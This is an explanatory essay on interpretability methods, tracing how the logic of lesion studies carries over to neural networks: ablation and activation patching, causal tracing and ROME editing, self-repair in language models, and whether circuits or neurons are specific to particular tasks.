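If a brain injury leaves a patient unable to do arithmetic but still able to name colours, the injured region may not be specialised for arithmetic, because arithmetic may just be the harder task. Suppose both tasks draw on one general resource, and arithmetic needs 80% of it while naming colours needs 40%. Any injury that leaves 60% of the resource will then produce this pattern, wherever the injury is. *Causal Inferences in Repetitive Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Research* lists such differences between tasks among the weaknesses of a single dissociation, in which damage harms one task more than another.

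In 1955 Hans-Lukas Teuber introduced the term double dissociation for a stronger pattern. One lesion impairs task C but not task D, and a different lesion impairs D but not C. *A theory of visibility measures in the dissociation paradigm* includes a short proof of why this is stronger. Suppose that performance on both tasks depends only on the amount $p$ of a single process, so that

$$C = f(p), \qquad D = g(p)$$

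where a larger $p$ never lowers either score. If C is worse after the first lesion than after the second, the first lesion must have left less of $p$. But if D is better after the first lesion, that lesion must have left more of $p$. Both cannot be true, so the tasks depend on more than one process.

A double dissociation does not prove that each task has its own place in the network. Suppose two neurons both serve tasks C and D. Neuron 1 contributes 3 units to C and 1 to D, neuron 2 contributes 1 to C and 3 to D, and a task fails if it loses more than 2 units. Removing neuron 1 stops only C and removing neuron 2 stops only D, which is a perfect double dissociation without any specialised module. *Systemic neuropsychology* notes that researchers have long known of double dissociations in distributed networks. Young, Hilgetag and Scannell modelled the brain systems that orient an animal towards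 a stimulus, where some lesions have paradoxical effects, and concluded that neither single nor double dissociations reliably reveal what a structure does.

### Three ways to switch off a part

Neurologists have to work with the lesions that injuries cause, while researchers studying a neural network can choose exactly which part to remove. But they also have to choose what to replace that part's output with, because the later layers still need a number as input.

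Zero ablation sets the part's output to zero. If a neuron normally varies between 4 and 6, zero is an extreme value that the rest of the network may never have received in training. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average, here about 5, which removes information about the current input but keeps the usual level. The average can also be unnatural, because a neuron that is always either 0 or 10 never outputs 5. Resample ablation uses the part's output on another, randomly chosen input. The part does produce this value, but its combination with the other values in the network may be impossible.

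In activation patching, the researcher chooses the other input deliberately. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the method to a language model that carries information along the text without attention. The model answers "basketball" when prompted for the sport Michael Jordan professionally played, and "soccer" when the subject is Pelé. The researcher runs the Pelé prompt again but replaces one internal state with the corresponding state from the Jordan run. If the answer moves towards basketball, that state carries information that distinguishes the two men and that the model can use. The test cannot identify the parts that process the words "professionally played", because those words are the same in both prompts.

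Ablation tests whether the model needs a part, while patching a correct state into a failing run tests whether restoring that part is enough to bring the answer back.

### Tracing a fact through GPT

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) made the best-known attempt to locate a function in a language model, in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. They looked for where GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, retrieves facts such as the city where the Space Needle stands. Their method, causal tracing, runs the model three times.

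In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle", and the researchers record every internal state. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the numbers that represent the words "The Space Needle", so the model can no longer tell what the sentence is about and usually gets the answer wrong. In the third run, they corrupt the subject again but restore a single state, at one token and one layer, to its clean value. The indirect effect of that state is

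$$\mathrm{IE} = P_{\text{restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{corrupted}}(\text{Seattle})$$

and repeating the third run for every token and layer produces a map of the states that matter.

Across 1,000 factual statements, corrupting the subject lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Two regions of the map had large effects. One was in the last layers at the end of the prompt, as expected, because the model is about to give its answer there. The other was in the middle layers at the last token of the subject, where restoring a single state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points, almost half of the loss.

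Meng and colleagues then restored the outputs of MLP blocks and of attention separately. At the last subject token, the MLP blocks recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. When they restored a state but held the MLP blocks at that token to their corrupted values, states in the lowest layers lost their effect, so those states must have worked through the MLP blocks that followed. The team proposed that middle MLP blocks take in a representation of the subject and output memorized facts about it, which attention later carries to the end of the sentence.

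The same pattern has turned up in other kinds of model. The Mamba study found the early site at the last subject token, although no single component was specific to it. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) examined four models that fill in hidden words instead of writing from left to right, and reports both sites in all four.

If the middle MLP blocks store facts, changing their weights should change the facts. Meng and colleagues treated the second weight table of one block, $W_2$, as a memory that turns a key $k$ into a value $v$. The key is the pattern of neuron activations that the subject produces, and the value is an output that makes the model give the new answer, which they find by optimisation. Their editing method, ROME, replaces $W_2$ with

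$$W_2' = W_2 + \frac{(v - W_2 k)\,(C^{-1}k)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k)^{\top}k}$$

where $C$ summarises the activations that ordinary Wikipedia text produces and helps to limit the disturbance to other memories. Multiplying $W_2'$ by $k$ gives exactly $v$. On one set of 10,000 test facts, the edited model gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing.

The edit worked at the place tracing had identified, but it might have worked just as well somewhere else, so its success isn't strong evidence that the function sits there.

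### Does tracing show where to edit?

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, checked this one fact at a time, using 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights and 28 layers, completed correctly. The results varied a great deal between facts, which averages had hidden. ROME's usual target in GPT-J is layer 6, but tracing placed many individual facts well away from that layer, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

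For each fact, the team restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers at a time and computed the fraction of the lost probability that this recovered. With the Space Needle, the probability of "Seattle" was 0.923 in the clean run and 0.001 in the corrupted run, so restoring it to 0.462 would score 0.5. They then used ROME to insert a false answer at each of several layers in turn, and scored each edit by how much it raised the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

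If editing a fact works better where the model stores it, edit success should rise with the tracing score. The correlation between them was −0.13 at layer 6 and close to zero at most other layers. Hase and colleagues also measured how much of the variation in edit success each factor explained. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7%, the tracing score alone explained 1.6%, and the two together explained 94.8%. The tracing score therefore adds almost nothing to a prediction of edit success once the edited layer is known.

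One reason for caution is that ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to explain. The paraphrase scores, which measure whether an edit carries over to reworded prompts, are more informative because the choice of layer explained only 27.9% of their variation. Adding the tracing score raised this to just 30.3%.

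Hase and colleagues also considered that inserting a false fact might be the wrong test, so they devised four other editing problems, some much closer to tracing. One of their prompts was "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". They tried each problem with ROME, with a related method that spreads the change over five layers, and with ordinary further training of one layer or five.

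| Editing problem | Goal of the edit | Most that tracing added to the variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Error injection (the original) | Answer "Sweden" | 0.2 points |
| Tracing reversal | Give the answer that the corrupted run gave | 1.5 points |
| Fact erasure | Make "Spain" less likely | 0.3 points |
| Fact amplification | Make "Spain" more likely | 1.1 points |
| Fact forcing | Answer "Spain" although noise hides the subject | 3.2 points |

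The gain was small even for fact forcing, where one would most expect a connection because it uses the same noisy input as tracing and has the same goal. The results barely changed for the 74 facts that tracing located in only a few layers, or when the team located facts by setting MLP outputs to zero instead of restoring them.

They suggest this is because tracing and editing measure different things. Tracing shows where the model's states carry information about the answer as it reads the sentence, while editing shows where changing the weights can alter the answer. They write, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Each layer adds to a running total, so a strong enough change in one layer can override what several others contribute.

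Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could hold any fact, so the negative result contradicts their hypothesis less than it first appears to. The two teams do disagree about how interchangeable layers are. Both cite experiments on BERT by Sumu Zhao and colleagues, one as evidence that layers can be swapped with little effect, and the other as evidence that arbitrary swaps do great damage. Both could be right if only nearby layers are interchangeable.

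Hase and colleagues credit tracing with revealing the role of early and middle MLP blocks at the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it targets that token than when it targets another. They add that a fact-by-fact comparison of tokens would be stronger evidence. They studied only two models and short English prompts, but their result undercuts the common practice of supporting a claim about location with a successful edit there, which is little evidence that the location is special unless edits elsewhere fail.

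### Networks that compensate for damage

Ablating a part of a model can also have little effect on the output even when that part contributed a lot to it. Kevin Wang and colleagues found this in 2022 while studying how GPT-2 Small predicts which of two people's names comes next in a sentence. Certain attention heads, called name movers, copy the correct name to the output. When the researchers removed these heads, other heads later in the model started copying the name instead.

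McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, measured such compensation by comparing a layer's direct and total effects on the logit of the predicted token, which is the score a model gives a token before turning scores into probabilities. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to that logit. The total effect is the change in the logit when one ablates the layer and lets every later layer respond. In a language model with 7 billion weights, tested on 1,209 factual prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect for most prompts and layers. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer should also disrupt the later layers that rely on its output.

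McGrath and colleagues found two responses behind this. A later attention layer often contributed more than before, and late MLP blocks, which had been pushing the predicted token's logit down, pushed less once the layer promoting that token was gone. Suppose a layer adds 1 to a logit and a later block responds by subtracting 0.7. With the layer removed, the block no longer subtracts, so the logit falls by only 0.3. For middle layers, the two responses together made up for about 70% of the drop in the logit. Wang's team had suspected that such backups came from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network and so rewards having backups, but the model McGrath's team studied had been trained without it.

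In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) extended the work to single attention heads and ordinary text. If a head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and removing the head lowers that logit by only 0.2, they count the other 0.3 as self-repair. They found self-repair for many heads in the later layers of several models, but the amount varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes the model overcompensated and predicted the correct token more strongly without the head.

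Part of this has nothing to do with backups. Before computing logits, a model divides the residual stream by a number $S$ that is proportional to the stream's overall size. A useful head tends to agree with the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream smaller, and dividing by the smaller number $S'$ amplifies everything that remains. For a head in the last layer, with nothing after it to compensate, the change in the logit is

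$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\mathrm{DE}$$

where $\Delta\mathrm{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Take a logit of 10, a head that contributed 0.5, and a ratio $S/S'$ of 1.02. The first term is 0.2 and the second is −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this rescaling makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect in many layers. Zero ablation can exaggerate it. With one last-layer head, setting the output to zero sometimes raised the right token's logit even though the head had been helping. They therefore advise against zero ablation, or suggest keeping the rescaling fixed.

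Other mechanisms look more like a division of labour. *Copy Suppression* (2023) traces some of the recovery in GPT-2 Small to later heads that normally suppress the name that the name movers predict. When the name movers are removed, these heads suppress that name less. Rushing and Nanda found that a few neurons in MLP blocks often did much of the repair, though the neurons differed between prompts.

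It is still unclear why training produces self-repair. Rushing and Nanda tentatively suggest that each layer refines a draft of the answer in the residual stream, so a later head will do a job if earlier heads haven't done it. When they gave the backup heads the stream that the name movers normally read, the backups started copying names. But heads that look up the previous token do not seem to have backups, and some known circuits are too intricate for several layers to repeat.

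Self-repair is usually incomplete, so ablation can still help find circuits. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few parts matter so much more than the rest that even a large underestimate of their importance will rarely hide them. Ablation is most likely to miss a part when its importance is borderline, or when the test uses a narrow set of prompts on which the network compensates nearly completely for its loss.

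### What happened to the zebra finches

In neuroscience, damage has also led to the opposite error, making a region look more important than it is. In *Acute off-target effects of neural circuit manipulations*, Otchy, Wolff and colleagues (2015) studied the courtship song that each male zebra finch learns and then repeats almost unchanged. A brain region called HVC is essential for the song's timing and receives excitatory signals from another region, Nif.

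When the researchers silenced Nif on both sides of the brain with a drug, the birds usually sang within 20 minutes, but their songs resembled the babbling of young birds. Injecting the drug slightly above Nif, closer to HVC, left the song intact, so the change was not caused by the drug leaking into HVC. By the usual reasoning, Nif helps to produce the song. But when the researchers permanently destroyed Nif in other birds, the song was close to normal when the birds first sang again two days later, so they had recovered it without relearning it through practice.

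To find out what happened in between, Otchy and colleagues destroyed Nif on one side while recording from HVC. Activity in HVC dropped immediately and recovered over the following hours, and by the second day the song had reliably returned to its earlier form. The loss of Nif's input had temporarily left HVC too inactive to function normally. The team found the same mismatch in rats trained to press a lever twice, 700 milliseconds apart. Silencing part of the motor cortex ruined the skill, but rats with permanent damage there performed it normally when tested days later.

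In songbirds, the brain region Nif has been described as having a permissive role in adult song, meaning that another region, HVC, needs Nif's input to function but gets no essential information about the song from it. A region that supplies such information has an instructive role. Silencing a region isn't enough to show which of the two roles it has.

However, recovery from permanent damage can be slow or incomplete. *Recovery of a learned behavior despite partial restoration of neuronal dynamics* describes birds after researchers permanently muted many of HVC's inhibitory neurons. The birds' songs stayed severely disrupted for 30 to 90 days before recovering, and some HVC activity remained abnormal afterwards.

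Hu and colleagues compare the finches to self-repair in language models, because in both cases the measured effect depends on how the rest of the system reacts. But a language model compensates within a single run, with its weights fixed, and has no process like the one that restored HVC over several hours. An ablated network is always like a bird shortly after the injection. A large effect may therefore mean only that later layers failed on an unfamiliar input, and a small one may mean that they compensated. Retraining the damaged network would not closely match the birds' recovery either, since it would let the network learn the task again.

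### A chip with a known answer

Jonas and Kording damaged a chip one transistor at a time. Engineers can look up how the chip works to check whether a lesion study found the right answer, which nobody can do for brains or language models. Removing any one of 385 transistors stopped the chip from running one or two of the three video games.

Suppose that removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders. This double dissociation shows that the games do not depend on a single shared process. It would be wrong to conclude that the chip also has a place for each game, because the transistors only carry out general operations. Jonas and Kording expect that the results would not carry over to another game.

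"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" grants that larger lesions, such as removing the whole graphics chip, might separate functions more sensibly, but denies that this would amount to understanding. That would require describing a part's inputs, outputs and the transformation between them well enough to build a replacement.

Jonas and Kording could only compare whole games, which differ in many ways, but researchers who study neural networks can compare two prompts that differ in a single name. Patching between such prompts comes much closer to isolating one operation, though a task that looks simple to a person may still require many operations inside the model.

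### What an ablation supports

If ablating a head lowers a model's score on a task, the model's output depended on that head's activation, at least for those prompts and that replacement value. Showing that the head is specific to the task also requires comparisons with other tasks and other heads. The effect should also appear under another kind of ablation, because an effect that appears only when the head's output is set to zero may come from the zero value itself rather than from losing the head's information.

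Finding no effect after damage supports a weaker conclusion than finding one, because another part may serve as a backup. *Methods matter*, a guide to lesion techniques, describes two brain areas in animals that can each trigger rapid eye movements. Permanently destroying either one causes only temporary problems, while destroying both causes lasting ones. Hu and colleagues cite a similar experiment on mice preparing to make a movement. When Nuo Li and colleagues (2016) briefly silenced one side of the motor cortex, its activity soon returned to the pattern it would have had without the silencing. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the delay preceding the movement ended. Each side could evidently restore the other, which silencing only one side would not have revealed.

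Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, make such joint removals systematic. They score each unit by its Shapley value, a measure from game theory that averages the unit's contribution over all combinations of intact and missing units. If either of two units is enough for a task, removing one at a time gives neither any credit. The Shapley value gives each half the credit, because each unit adds everything when the other is missing and nothing when the other is present.

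The team applied this to Mixtral 8x7B, a language model with eight alternative MLP blocks, called experts, in each of its 32 layers. Removing the 70 experts that contributed least to arithmetic lowered its accuracy on school maths problems by only 14%, and removing a single important expert did about as much damage. However, testing every combination of parts soon becomes impossible. Twenty parts have more than a million combinations, and The Transmitter's *Trading places* points out that fully explaining a circuit can require a number of interventions that grows exponentially with the number of neurons.

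A complete list of necessary parts would still not show what each one does. Hu and colleagues recommend stating what operation a part is thought to perform, then testing predictions that follow from it. If a head copies names, patching in its activation from a sentence about Anna should make the model write "Anna". Patching in its activation from a differently worded sentence with the original name should change very little. A head that only keeps later layers working, as Nif keeps HVC working, would fail the first test no matter how much damage removing it caused.

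## Do different tasks use different parts of a network?

A part of a network can be necessary for a task without being specific to it. Suppose removing one attention head lowers a model's accuracy on addition by 60 points. If it also lowers accuracy on every other task by 60 points, the model needs the head for addition, but the head isn't specifically an addition head. Testing only addition wouldn't show whether the head also matters for other tasks. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, therefore found circuits for six tasks in the same models, removed each circuit in turn and measured the damage to performance on all six tasks.

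### Consistent circuits and specific circuits

The tasks were two-digit addition, true-or-false logic, the name-prediction task that Kevin Wang's team had studied in GPT-2, a multiple-choice question about colours mentioned in a passage, and an easy and a hard set of science exam questions. The five models had between 2.6 and 4 billion weights. For each of 1,000 examples of a task, Li and Subramani scored every part of the model with a fast approximation to activation patching and kept the top 10%. A task's circuit, $S$, consisted of the parts kept in at least half of the examples.

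They did this twice, once using components (whole attention heads and whole MLP blocks) as the parts and once using individual MLP neurons. The models have between 234 and 1,188 components and between about 229,000 and 350,000 MLP neurons.

If $C_i$ is the circuit for example $i$ and there are $n$ examples, reuse is the average share of an example's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

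If 16 of the 20 parts in an example's circuit are in $S$, that example contributes 0.8. High reuse means the model relies on mostly the same parts from one example to the next.

Necessity compares removing the circuit with removing a random set of other parts, equal in size and in its mix of heads and MLP blocks:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{acc}(\text{random set removed}) - \text{acc}(S \text{ removed})}{\text{acc}(\text{intact model})}$$

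If accuracy is 90% in the intact model, 80% without the random set and 35% without the circuit, necessity is 0.5.

For specificity, let $\Delta_A^B$ be the number of accuracy points that task $A$ loses when task $B$'s circuit is removed. The specificity gap of task $A$ is the damage from removing its own circuit minus the average damage from removing the other five:

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

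If addition loses 70 points when its own circuit is removed and an average of 68 when another task's circuit is removed, the gap is only 2 points, even though addition clearly needs its own circuit.

Li and Subramani scored the parts with two methods, EAP-IG and RelP. EAP-IG estimates how much swapping a part's activation would change the output, using the output's slope averaged over several points between two inputs. Arora and colleagues had already used RelP to find small neuron circuits.

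| Measure | Components, EAP-IG | Components, RelP | Neurons, EAP-IG | Neurons, RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median reuse | 88.6% | 78.4% | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average necessity | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.49 | 0.50 |
| Average specificity gap (points) | 0.7 | 5.4 | 29.4 | 26.8 |

The component circuits were consistent across examples but hardly specific to their tasks, since removing another task's circuit did nearly as much damage as removing the task's own. The neuron circuits were specific to their tasks, but few neurons recurred from one example to the next. Replacing activations with their averages instead of zeros gave the same pattern with slightly larger gaps.

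A model could follow the same procedure on every example and still use different neurons for "Bilbo" and "Frodo", so low reuse doesn't necessarily mean that it solves each example in a different way. On the name task, removing the shared neurons left accuracy unchanged. In one model, Gemma 2 2B, accuracy also stayed at 100% after removing the sparse autoencoder latents that recurred across examples, but removing each example's own top latents made the right name far less likely. Li and Subramani conclude that the recurring latents encode the sentence template, while the latents that select the name vary.

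### Why component circuits overlap so much

Li and Subramani compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the intersection over union from Network Dissection applied to lists of parts. If two circuits have ten parts each and share four, they have 16 distinct parts in total, so the index is 4/16, or 0.25.

The component circuits that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average index of 0.23, which means that lists of equal length would share fewer than four in ten components. For neuron circuits, the average was 0.16. But the component circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an index of 0.56, or about seven in ten components shared. The choice of method changed a circuit more than the choice of task did, which is a good reason to distrust a claim about "the" circuit for a task if the claim rests on one method.

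Some of the overlap between tasks arises because there are few components to choose from. Gemma 2 2B has 208 attention heads and 26 MLP blocks, so a circuit made of the top 10% has about 24 components. EAP-IG ranked the MLP blocks so highly that they made up over 90% of the circuits in this model. Two circuits of that size drawn almost entirely from the same 26 blocks have to be nearly identical, whatever the tasks. But each block contains 9,216 neurons, so two tasks could use the same block without using any of the same neurons.

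In the larger Llama 3.2 3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. Fourteen were MLP blocks and three were attention heads. One head mostly attended to the marker at the start of the text, while the other two attended to the relevant words whatever the task was. These 17 components look like general-purpose parts, although nobody has worked out what the 14 MLP blocks contribute.

Li and Subramani also removed only the components that were in one task's circuit but not in another's. For most tasks, this affected the other tasks about as much as the task itself. The exception was addition, which lost 95% of its accuracy while the other tasks lost an average of 25%.

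Autoencoder latents did not resolve the trade-off between consistency and specificity. In Gemma 2 2B, latent circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits and equally specific, but their average reuse was 17.3%, compared with 9.4% for neurons and over 90% for components. The study included no models above 4 billion weights and no multi-step tasks. A larger model might have room for circuits that are both consistent and specific.

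### Four kinds of task in larger models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that different tasks use different neurons. The researchers studied six models with 24 to 123 billion weights on 46 tasks in four domains: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), social reasoning and physical reasoning. They chose these domains because each corresponds to a separate network of regions in the human brain.

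Each task consisted of pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. For each task, the team found the 0.1% of MLP neurons that contributed most to the correct answer. These sets of neurons overlapped by an average of 12.9% for two tasks in the same domain and 3.0% for two tasks in different domains. Two random selections of this size would overlap by about 0.05%, so even tasks in different domains share more neurons than expected by chance.

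The team then replaced the activations of one task's neurons with their values on the alternative prompt and tested the model on another task. They did this for all 2,070 ordered pairs of tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9% when the two tasks were in the same domain and by 2.5% when they were not.

| Domain of the replaced neurons | Drop on other tasks in that domain | Drop on tasks in other domains |
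|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

The groups an algorithm formed from overlap alone came close to matching the four domains. They scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the score expected by chance.

Neurons for the four domains were mostly in the same middle and late layers, though language neurons were also common in early ones. So each domain has its own neurons but not its own region of the network. Li and Subramani also found that their tasks shared MLP blocks but not the neurons inside them.

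Tasks in the same domain also share vocabulary, so the overlap might reflect their topic instead of the reasoning they require. Social tasks mention people and feelings, for example, while physical tasks mention objects and materials. Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which handles such words but can't do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, the analysis separated language from everything else, but it did not separate the three kinds of reasoning from each other. GPT-2 is also much smaller than the other models, so reasoning ability may not be the only cause of this difference. However, controls for prompt similarity also showed that meaning did not explain all of the overlap.

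Near-duplicates, such as the same sums written in digits and in words, also raise the average within a domain. Because the team selected neurons for a task as a whole, the results don't show that each example uses the same neurons. Li and Subramani found low reuse of neurons, and the same could be true here.

### Do language models have a language network?

An earlier search for specialised units used a method from brain imaging. Neuroscientists find the language regions in a person's brain by comparing its activity when the person reads sentences and when they read strings of non-words. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) gave language models 240 sentences and 240 strings of non-words, and selected the 1% of units whose activation differed most between the two.

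Ablating these units badly impaired the models' language. Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" by repeating the word "fool". Across ten models, ablating just 0.125% of the units clearly lowered scores on three language benchmarks, while ablating the same number of random units had little effect. The team also looked for units specialised for other tasks, but found units for demanding arithmetic in only three of the ten models and units for reasoning about other people's beliefs in only four.

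These ablations show that the models need the units for language, but not whether they also need them for other tasks. A person with damage confined to the brain's language regions can often still do arithmetic. But AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that an ablated model can't understand any question, so it fails at every task given in words.

Outlier activations may also explain the damage. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, point out that some units have activations up to 20 times larger than others in their layer. A search for large differences in activation will tend to pick these outliers, and setting them to zero can severely impair a model whatever they represent. Random units are a weak control because a random selection contains few outliers.

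Follow-up work gave further reasons for doubt. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*, used the method to select units for arithmetic and for reasoning about beliefs in 16 models, five of which also process images. Ablating the selected units did not hurt performance significantly more than ablating random ones. On one maths benchmark, ablating the units with the *lowest* activation hurt performance most. Ablating the units selected for arithmetic also hurt performance on questions about beliefs more than ablating the units selected for beliefs.

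Han and colleagues avoided some of these problems. They studied neurons inside the MLP blocks, whereas the localizer studies used the outputs of whole layers, which are coordinates of the residual stream, a space with no privileged basis. They also chose neurons by their estimated effect on the answer rather than by how active they were. Replacing the language neurons caused grammatical errors but largely preserved the models' reasoning. However, their language tasks depend on narrow contrasts, such as "key" and "keys", so the neurons they found may be only a small part of what a model needs to read a question.

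Hanna and colleagues looked for a language network in models with 2 to 8 billion weights. They compared circuits for five tasks about grammar and word meaning with circuits for five tasks that need facts or reasoning. Each circuit was a set of connections between whole components. The median overlap was 0.15 between two language tasks and 0.11 between a language task and another kind of task, too small a difference to suggest a single language network. But when they ran one task's circuit on another task, the language circuits did better on other language tasks than on tasks that need facts or reasoning. Circuits may therefore have related functions while sharing few connections, and comparing only their connections would miss this.

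Experiments that compare languages give similarly mixed results. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) reports ablating neurons selective for Chinese or for English in 17 models. Ablating the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in all 17, but ablating the English neurons hurt English significantly more in only five, so only those five showed a full double dissociation. The results also depended on how the neurons were scored. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) describes a core of weights that matter for every language tested. Setting the top 1% of these weights to zero made the model several orders of magnitude worse at predicting text, while removing weights important for one language did more selective damage. Zeroing has the drawbacks already described, but a shared core with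 smaller specialised parts would explain why clean double dissociations are rare.

### Groups in the wiring and built-in experts

It is also possible to look for modules without choosing any tasks, by examining the weights. In this approach a network is a graph in which neurons are points and large weights are strong links, and a clustering algorithm looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links between them. A common measure is the normalised cut:

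$$\text{Ncut} = \sum_k \frac{\text{cut}(G_k)}{\text{vol}(G_k)}$$

Here $\text{cut}(G_k)$ is the total strength of the links that leave group $k$, and $\text{vol}(G_k)$ adds up the strength of all the links of each neuron in the group. Suppose a network splits into two groups, each with a volume of 100, and the links between them have a total strength of 10. The normalised cut is 10/100 + 10/100, or 0.2. Randomly halving a network that has no such groups would give about 1.

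Han and colleagues cite 2021 work by Hod, Casper, Filan and others as evidence that modules sometimes emerge in training without being designed. But a low cut shows only that groups of neurons are weakly connected to each other. A tightly linked group could serve every task, and the neurons for one task could be scattered across several groups. To connect a group to a task, researchers still have to remove the group and compare how much performance drops on each task.

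Engineers build separate parts, called experts, into a mixture-of-experts model. A small network called a router sends each token to a few of them. Han and colleagues note that developers adopted this design mainly for efficiency, because the model uses only some of its weights on each token. Training adjusts the router to improve the model's predictions, which does not require one expert for chemistry and another for law.

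Dixit and colleagues removed experts from Mixtral and showed that maths depends on some more than others. However, those same experts might be just as important for history. Mixture of Cognitive Reasoners, a 2026 model, has experts that its developers pushed to specialise as brain networks do. According to Han and colleagues, it reasoned as well as before and was easier to interpret and steer. A model can therefore have specialised experts without reasoning worse, but this is no evidence that an ordinary router would produce them or divide its tokens by topic.

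### When training should separate tasks

Whether two tasks should share parts of a network depends first on whether they need the same operation. If a single weight $w$ serves both tasks and each works best at $w = 1$, sharing it adds no loss, and training on one task also improves the other. If one works best at $w = 1$ and the other at $w = -1$, with losses $(w-1)^2$ and $(w+1)^2$, the best compromise is $w = 0$, where each task has a loss of 1. Separate weights would bring both losses to zero.

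Different kinds of grammatical agreement seem to depend on the same units, as Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) found in *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models*. Ablating the top 0.5% of units lowered performance on a grammar benchmark by an average of 5.34%, compared with 0.97% for random units. When they ablated 5%, the drops were 15.17% and 12.72%, so most of the damage no longer depended on which units they chose.

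Li and Subramani suggest that this sort of sharing may help models generalise, because an operation such as looking something up in the context is useful in many tasks. If so, overlapping circuits are sometimes an accurate description of the model, not a failure of the method.

Han and colleagues attribute the separation to interference between skills. Predicting the next word of a detective novel may require logic, an understanding of motives and some physics at once, and the signals for each have to stay distinguishable. Interference can also happen during training, when an update that improves one skill disturbs the neurons that another skill uses.

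Superposition complicates this argument. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, features that rarely occur together could share neurons with the least interference. Arithmetic and social reasoning seldom occur in the same sentence, so we might expect a model with too few neurons to use the same ones for both. The interference explanation is more plausible if the skills are often needed together, if interference during training matters more than interference on a single input, or if the model has more neurons than it needs. The four domains appeared in models with at least 24 billion weights, which is consistent with the last possibility, but Han and colleagues did not test how separation changes with size among models that can all do the tasks.

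They also argue that separation can't come from a need to save energy, as it might in a brain, since nothing in a language model's training objective penalises active neurons. They probably dismiss this explanation too quickly, because Whittington and Dorrell's energy argument for separate neurons partly applies to training methods that penalise large weights. Such a penalty could encourage specialisation even if active neurons aren't penalised.

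A neuron's position within an ordinary layer is arbitrary, but Whittington and Dorrell note that penalizing long connections causes neurons with similar responses to cluster together.

AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, used a stand-in for such a penalty. They took an existing model that processes text, images and sound, gave each unit a position on a flat sheet, and trained the model further with the loss

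$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \alpha L_{\text{spatial}}$$

The second term is small when nearby units on the sheet respond similarly and distant units do not, and $\alpha$ sets its weight. The resulting model, Topo-Omni, developed clusters of units that responded most strongly to faces, scenes, objects or written words.

When the team suppressed the 10% of units in the vision part of the model that were most selective for faces, the model's ability to identify faces fell almost to zero, while its accuracy on bodies, scenes and objects stayed largely intact. Suppressing the units for bodies, scenes or objects made face identification only slightly worse. When the team instead drove 15% of the face units towards "face", the model detected a face in nearly every picture, including pictures without one.

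This is much closer to the textbook lesion result than anything from ordinary language models. The spatial term also had little effect on accuracy. On a test that combines images, sound and text, Topo-Omni answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 43.7% for the same model trained further without the term.

But the spatial term may have done more to gather the specialised units together than to create them. The comparison model without it matched the responses of human brain regions about as well, and the Topo-Omni team acknowledge that researchers can run similar ablations on models with no layout. Han and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Katharina Dobs and others in which image networks trained on both faces and objects split into two specialised subnetworks without a penalty on distance. Faces and objects may be different enough that a network does better with separate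 neurons for each, wherever those neurons are on the sheet.

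## Simple laws of training and scale

A physicist can try to describe a network without asking what any particular neuron does, much as the gas law describes a gas without reference to individual molecules. Simon and colleagues argue that a theory of this kind, which they call "learning mechanics", is already emerging.

### The case for a mechanics of learning

Scientists who study a complex system usually have to infer its laws of motion from observations. For a neural network they already know the law, because people chose it. In its simplest form, called gradient descent, each training step changes the weights $\theta$ by

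$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta \nabla L(\theta_t)$$

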